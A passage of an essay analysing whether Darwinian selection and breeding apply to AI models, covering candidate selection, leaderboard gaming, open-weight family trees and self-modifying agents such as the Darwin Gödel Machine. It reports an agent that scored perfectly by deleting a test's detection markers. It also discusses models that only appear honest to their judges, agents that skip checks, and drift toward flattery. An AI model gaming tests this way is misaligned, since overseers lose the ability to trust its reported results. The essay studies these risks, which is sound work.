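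Natural selection can eventually correct the mistake, because a lineage that uses 60 percent still grows faster. But its advantage under the formula is now only about 2 percent per generation, so a lineage that starts as one in 10,000 would need roughly 460 generations to reach half the population. Correction takes longer when the wrong target is closer to the right one.

The market is even less likely to correct such errors among frontier models. With five lineages and a 2 percent advantage, N times s is 0.1, so chance would matter far more than the advantage. If every company aims at the same faulty benchmark, customers have no better lineage to switch to. In Lo and Zhao's model, the right behaviour is by definition the one that produces the most growth. AI companies grow by offering what sells, which may or may not be good for users.

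This kind of mistake has already happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental program in which AI agents rewrite their own code and keep the versions that score best. Boudry counts it as breeding because people set its main benchmarks. Lo and Zhao report that one of its descendants earned a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by deleting the markers the test used to detect it. The test measured the wrong thing, and that was enough to produce this result without a market reward or a selfish motive.

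Some goals are much easier to specify than others. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's announcement that about 10,000 agents spent 88 hours searching for a solution to a famous problem about fluid flow, then 17 hours formalising and verifying the proposed proof in a proof-checking language. A proof checker can reject a faulty step. No comparable check exists for honesty, so a large search for a more honest model may find one that only looks honest to its judge.

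Lo and Zhao also find that an agent trying to keep its costs down should search less when progress is harder. In one of their examples, it tries nine variants per generation on the easiest problems but only three when each attempt can close at most a fifth of the gap. If character is harder to improve than coding, an AI system that allocated its own research budget this way would try fewer variants of character.

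### Who chooses when AI does the research?

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so the figure is rough. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities.

Even a much higher share would not necessarily mean that Claude was choosing its successor's character. Someone has to decide what the new model should be like, produce candidates, judge them and approve one for release. If AI only produces the candidates, people still select among them. Their control weakens most if AI also judges the candidates, because errors in judging are the ones that faster search makes worse.

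Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI that planned its own evolution would not be subject to blind selection either, because its foresight would determine which features survived. This is a sound objection to predicting selfishness from Darwin's theory, but it also removes the reason to expect domestication to make models docile, which was that people wanted docile models. An AI that set its own criteria might select for something else, or might pursue a badly specified human goal.

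Lo and Zhao therefore want people to remain able to reject changes and to redirect or suspend development. They also want independent tests before anyone adopts an improvement made by an AI. AI testers may not provide that independence, since frontier models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. If they also make the same mistakes when judging character, a developer that used a rival's model to check its own would gain little independence.

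## Do the larger populations inside and outside the companies change the answer?

Selection can be much stronger in these larger populations than in the market for flagship models. But only selection inside the companies directly shapes the next flagship, and the developer does that selecting.

Counting only public releases misses many variants of AI systems. Companies train several candidates for each model they release, outsiders modify open-weight models by the hundred thousand, and people keep rewriting the instructions and software around models that themselves stay the same. bturtel offers a theoretical reason to count these variants, arguing that evolution copies genes rather than bodies, and that in AI it would copy the traits and patterns of weights that get a model copied, rather than the whole model. On that view, a handful of companies could host a large evolving population.

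| Population | Size | Generation time | What successors inherit | Who selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates inside a company | Tens of near-final variants for one release; number of smaller runs unknown | No longer than the release cadence | Weights and training methods | The developer |
| Derivatives of open-weight models | Hundreds of thousands on one platform | About a month or less in the deepest family trees | Weights, with changes | People who modify and download models |
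| Agents built on a fixed base model | 80 per run in one experiment; unknown elsewhere | Hours | Prompts, tools and code | Whoever sets the tests, or the users |

### Candidates inside a company

During training, a company regularly saves copies of the network, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint from a run is a further-trained version of the one before, so they don't compete with each other. Competition begins when the company makes several finished versions from one base model and picks one to release.

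Companies rarely publish how many versions they try, but Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted some of them in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site converts the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 50 points wins about 57 percent of the votes between them. The site let some companies test several unreleased variants and publish only the best result.

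Singh and colleagues sampled matches between January and March 2025 and worked out which company had made each anonymous model. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for models that process images. Google tested ten, the startup Reka tested one, and academic laboratories tested none.

These counts are probably too low, because the sample covered only three months and left out other specialised leaderboards. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies on the leaderboard, so they have an interest in showing that the rules are unfair. But the number of variants doesn't depend on whether the rules are fair.

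### How much does picking the best achieve?

The formula that explained the rapid change in Belyaev's foxes is called the breeder's equation:

response = heritability × selection differential.

When a company chooses among candidates, the selection differential is how far the winner's test score lies above the average candidate's. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 5 candidates will on average be 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 27 will be 2.0 above it, the best of 100 will be 2.5, and the best of 1,000 will be 3.2. The early candidates therefore add the most, and going from 100 to 1,000 takes ten times as many candidates to gain another 0.7 standard deviations.

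Heritability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the candidates rather than from luck in the test. It is zero when the candidates are identical. Singh and colleagues tested this case by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model in the Arena without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. A company that published only the higher score would have ranked higher on the leaderboard without improving its model.

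Real variants do differ. Two versions of a larger Cohere model, both candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097. Suppose that the true scores of a company's variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 11, about what the margins of error for the identical copies imply. Heritability is then 0.77. The best of 27 variants would appear to be 46 points above average, and about 35 of those points would be real.

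Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but they report about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. These figures conflict because more variants can't produce a smaller gain under the same assumptions. The first figure implies a standard deviation of 65 points among variants, and the second implies 27. The 38-point gap between the two real variants fits the second better, although a single pair is weak evidence.

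Training a model towards the target can achieve more than picking among finished candidates. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70 percent. Its win rate on a test that closely tracks the Arena rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, which would equal a gain of about 200 points on the Arena's scale. The model's other abilities improved little.

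A good result on one test may do little for a lineage, as Meta's experience shows. Its high-scoring Arena entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model people could download. Llama 4 was still well behind the leader on Epoch's index, and the Llama line has probably ended.

### Traits that nobody meant to select

Choosing among candidates can also change traits that the developer isn't testing. If a trait correlates with the test score at r, picking a candidate that scores 2.0 standard deviations above average raises the trait by about 2.0 × r standard deviations.

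Suppose flattery has a correlation of only 0.1 with the score, and a company picks the highest-scoring of 27 candidates for each release. Each choice makes the model 0.2 standard deviations more flattering. After 12 releases, about as many as OpenAI and Anthropic have each made, the increases add up to 2.4 standard deviations, and the average candidate would be more flattering than 99 percent of the original candidates.

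The company would have trouble noticing the cause. Among 27 candidates, a correlation has to exceed 0.38 to be statistically significant. Even if the company pooled all 324 candidates from the 12 releases, a correlation of 0.1 would fall just short of significance.

This calculation assumes that each release builds on the previous winner, that new variants differ as much as the old ones did, and that nobody tests for flattery. The last assumption is the easiest to remove, because a company that measures flattery can reject the most flattering candidates or train the habit out, as OpenAI tried to do after its failure in April 2025.

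Still, selection inside companies is the best argument that a count of flagship models misses something important. With only five lineages, the market can hardly select for a trait that has little effect on a model's success. But a company that ranks dozens of candidates by the same test, release after release, can unintentionally select for a trait that slightly improves the score, even a selfish one.

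### Family trees of open-weight models

Hugging Face is the largest public collection of AI models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) gathered the records of all 1.86 million models on it. Many uploaders say which model they started from, so the researchers could link models into family trees. A model derived from another may be a fine-tune, a compressed copy, an adapter (a small add-on that changes a model's behaviour) or a merger of several models.

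One tree begins with a model from IBM's Granite series and contains 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen of these derive directly from IBM's model. Of those 18, 13 are compressed copies, and only two have derivatives of their own.

The deepest lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations. If such a line began after March 2022, when Hugging Face started recording upload dates, its generations lasted about a month or less on average. Most lines are much shorter. About 191,000 models were fine-tuned from a recorded parent, and only about 41,000 of these also have a recorded grandparent. Counting undocumented links would raise both numbers, but on this evidence a typical derivative is one step from its base model and has no derivatives of its own.

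Laufer and colleagues measured how similar models were by treating each model's labels, such as its licence, languages and task, as its DNA. They compared how often the same terms appeared in two models' labels, giving rare terms more weight. Models from the same family had more similar labels than random pairs did, and close relatives had more similar labels than distant ones.

But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, so they must have changed in similar ways. Random mutation would not produce this pattern. If each child changed a random 10 percent of its parent's labels, two siblings would differ in about 19 percent of them.

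The changes in individual traits confirm this. Derivatives had a different licence from their parents in 15 percent of 320,065 cases, usually because a more permissive licence had replaced a restrictive commercial one. The researchers could arrange the 20 most common licences in an order that 84 percent of the changes followed, whereas random changes would follow any given order only about half the time. Derivatives also listed fewer languages and tended strongly towards English. Their documentation was about half as long as their parents', and some of it was evidently machine-generated.

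Laufer and colleagues suggest that these trends reflect pressures from the market and from developers' habits. That may be right, but in the Price equation a consistent change from parent to child belongs to the transmission term, not the selection term. The direction of the changes doesn't show whether models with permissive licences leave more offspring than models with restrictive ones, which would be needed to show selection.

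The study also provides little evidence about character, because a model could become more deceptive without any change to its labels. For any trait that comes with the base model, there are fewer independent trials than derivatives. All 146 derivatives of the Granite model descend from the same weights, so they probably all started with any trait that IBM built in.

### Many breeders or an ecology?

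Müller and colleagues consider open-weight models a weak point of the domestication argument. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they object that he and Friederich assume centralised control. They say the situation "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology" when anyone can copy and modify a model cheaply, because users, hobbyists and competitors then all help decide which versions spread.

Boudry says this is still breeding, and he says the same about later users with other aims. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from the decisions of thousands of people rather than from a central programme, and those people often weren't trying to change the species.

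The trends on Hugging Face count against his claim that having many different breeders makes convergence on one selfish type less likely. Many people changed their models' licences and languages in the same directions without coordinating, presumably because they had similar incentives or used the same tools. Having many breeders produces variety only if the breeders want different things. If most of them want an agent that finishes the job by any means, their independent choices could all favour the same kind of agent.

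The unintended breeding that Boudry describes can also produce traits that the breeders don't want. Thousands of farmers in Asia weeded their rice fields by hand, pulling up the barnyard grass they could recognise. Over many generations, they unintentionally selected for a form of the grass that looks like young rice and is therefore harder to weed out.

Unlike barnyard grass, which sows its own seed, a model on Hugging Face multiplies only when somebody copies it. This supports Boudry's description of today's derivatives as bred rather than wild. The ecosystem scenario would begin when copies spread without anyone deciding to copy them.

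But a milder version of the problem can arise even when people do all the copying. Suppose a platform deleted every model that failed an automatic safety scan, and uploaders kept modifying their models until one passed. The surviving models would be good at passing the scan, but not necessarily safe. So whether people can see the trait they are selecting matters more than how many of them there are.

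### Agents that rewrite their own code

An AI agent consists of a base model and a scaffold, which is the set of prompts, tools and program code through which the model acts. People can change the scaffold in minutes without training anything. The simulated market of 20 agents showed how far prompts alone can evolve on one fixed model.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, let agents make such changes themselves. The name refers to a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are out of reach in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on tests instead. It begins with one coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for editing files, and repeats four steps:

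1. A fixed rule picks a parent from an archive of all earlier working agents. The rule favours high scores and few existing offspring, but every agent keeps some chance.
2. The parent reads the records of its own test attempts, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

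One run produced one new agent in each of 80 rounds and took about two weeks. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the first agent solved 20 percent of the tasks and the best agent solved 50 percent. The base model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't change. The gains came from better editing tools and procedures, such as making several attempts at a task and having a model choose among them.

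Keeping old agents mattered. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents. When the researchers kept only the latest working agent, one bad change made later improvements harder. Progress also slowed early when the first agent did all the rewriting, which suggests the later agents had become better at improving code.

The breeder's equation applies to these agents too. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 percent on a sample of 50 tasks. When the researchers ran both agents on the full test, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Only about 70 percent of the apparent gain remained, probably because choosing the top scorer among many agents on a small test partly selects for luck.

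Zhang and colleagues set the criteria by choosing the tests, and the agents couldn't alter the archive or the rule for picking parents. Boudry reports that Müller and colleagues nevertheless count the system among the techniques "edging closer" to an ecosystem. He is right that it is breeding, because no agent could reproduce unless the program selected it. But human criteria didn't guarantee the results people wanted. One descendant, for example, deleted the markers of made-up tool use.

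*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, also let agents edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the performance of all of an agent's descendants to guide the search, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. These designs widen what an agent can change, but an agent that improves how it produces successors still doesn't choose the criteria for selecting them unless it can also change the test.

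Testing only the base model would miss all of this evolution. This supports Rana and Singh's view that regulators should assess both what the model can do and how evolvable the surrounding agent system is.

### Can language models reproduce by themselves?

In principle, larger populations can change the answer. *Self-Replicating Language Models* tested selection mostly on tiny networks of at most about 1.2 million parameters. Each network produces a text that is both the program for training its offspring and the material the offspring learns. Errors in the text are the mutations. In a population of 100, the share of offspring that were exact copies of their parent rose from 5.5 to 92 percent in 16 generations, because accurate copiers left more working offspring.

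That success limits further evolution, since a population of perfect copies has no variation. Other researchers have already shown that a large model can copy its own weight file, but those copies can't evolve either unless something changes them. A large model could instead train a new one on its own outputs, which would introduce errors, but each offspring would take billions of tokens and days of computing. According to the study, this is technically and economically infeasible for now.

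Nine flagship models received a description of the task, and five wrote a tiny replicator whose offspring also reproduced. So the ability to create an evolving population is already fairly common, but its members would be far less capable than the model that wrote them.

### How could traits get back into a flagship model?

Selection among the candidates inside a company directly affects which frontier models compete, because the winner is the next release. If the company builds the following model on the winner's weights, that model starts with the winner's side effects as well as its strengths.

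Derivatives on Hugging Face are much less connected to the frontier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have little reason to build a flagship on an outsider's fine-tune, especially since the best open-weight models trail by about four months. When a developer trains a new base model, the line of fine-tunes built on the old one ends, because changes to one network's weights generally don't fit another.

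A derivative's trait can still return to the flagship even if its weights do not. Later models may learn from public text the derivative wrote, although filtering and the amount of other text will usually weaken its influence. More directly, a company may notice that an outsider's training method or dataset works and adopt it. The idea then comes from selection among derivatives, but the company deliberately chooses what to copy into its flagship.

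The route may be shorter for developers that publish their weights, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, because they can inspect the most popular derivatives of their own models or even merge one into the next release. Several of these developers are among those within a year of the leader, so the route matters more for that wider group than for the three companies that have held the record.

Scaffolds transfer most easily. Zhang and colleagues moved their best agent's code from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet without evolving it again, and it solved 59.5 percent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19 percent for the original scaffold. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the score rose from 23 to 33 percent. A company could therefore take a scaffold that evolved around one model and ship it with the next model, or with a rival's.

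A new scaffold changes how a product behaves without changing the network's weights. The trait enters the weights only if a developer trains on it, for example by training the next model to imitate the work of the highest-scoring agents. If those agents scored well partly by skipping checks, the model would learn to skip them. Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that rewrite their own training scripts and update the base model, but leave this to future work because of the cost. Frontier companies have far more compute and already use agents in their research, so this route is the most likely to become important.

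A harmful trait doesn't have to reach a flagship model to spread, though. If a prompt makes sales agents win more contracts by exaggerating what they can do, thousands of businesses might copy it while every frontier model stays the same. The small number of model lineages would not prevent this, because the prompts would be competing rather than the models.
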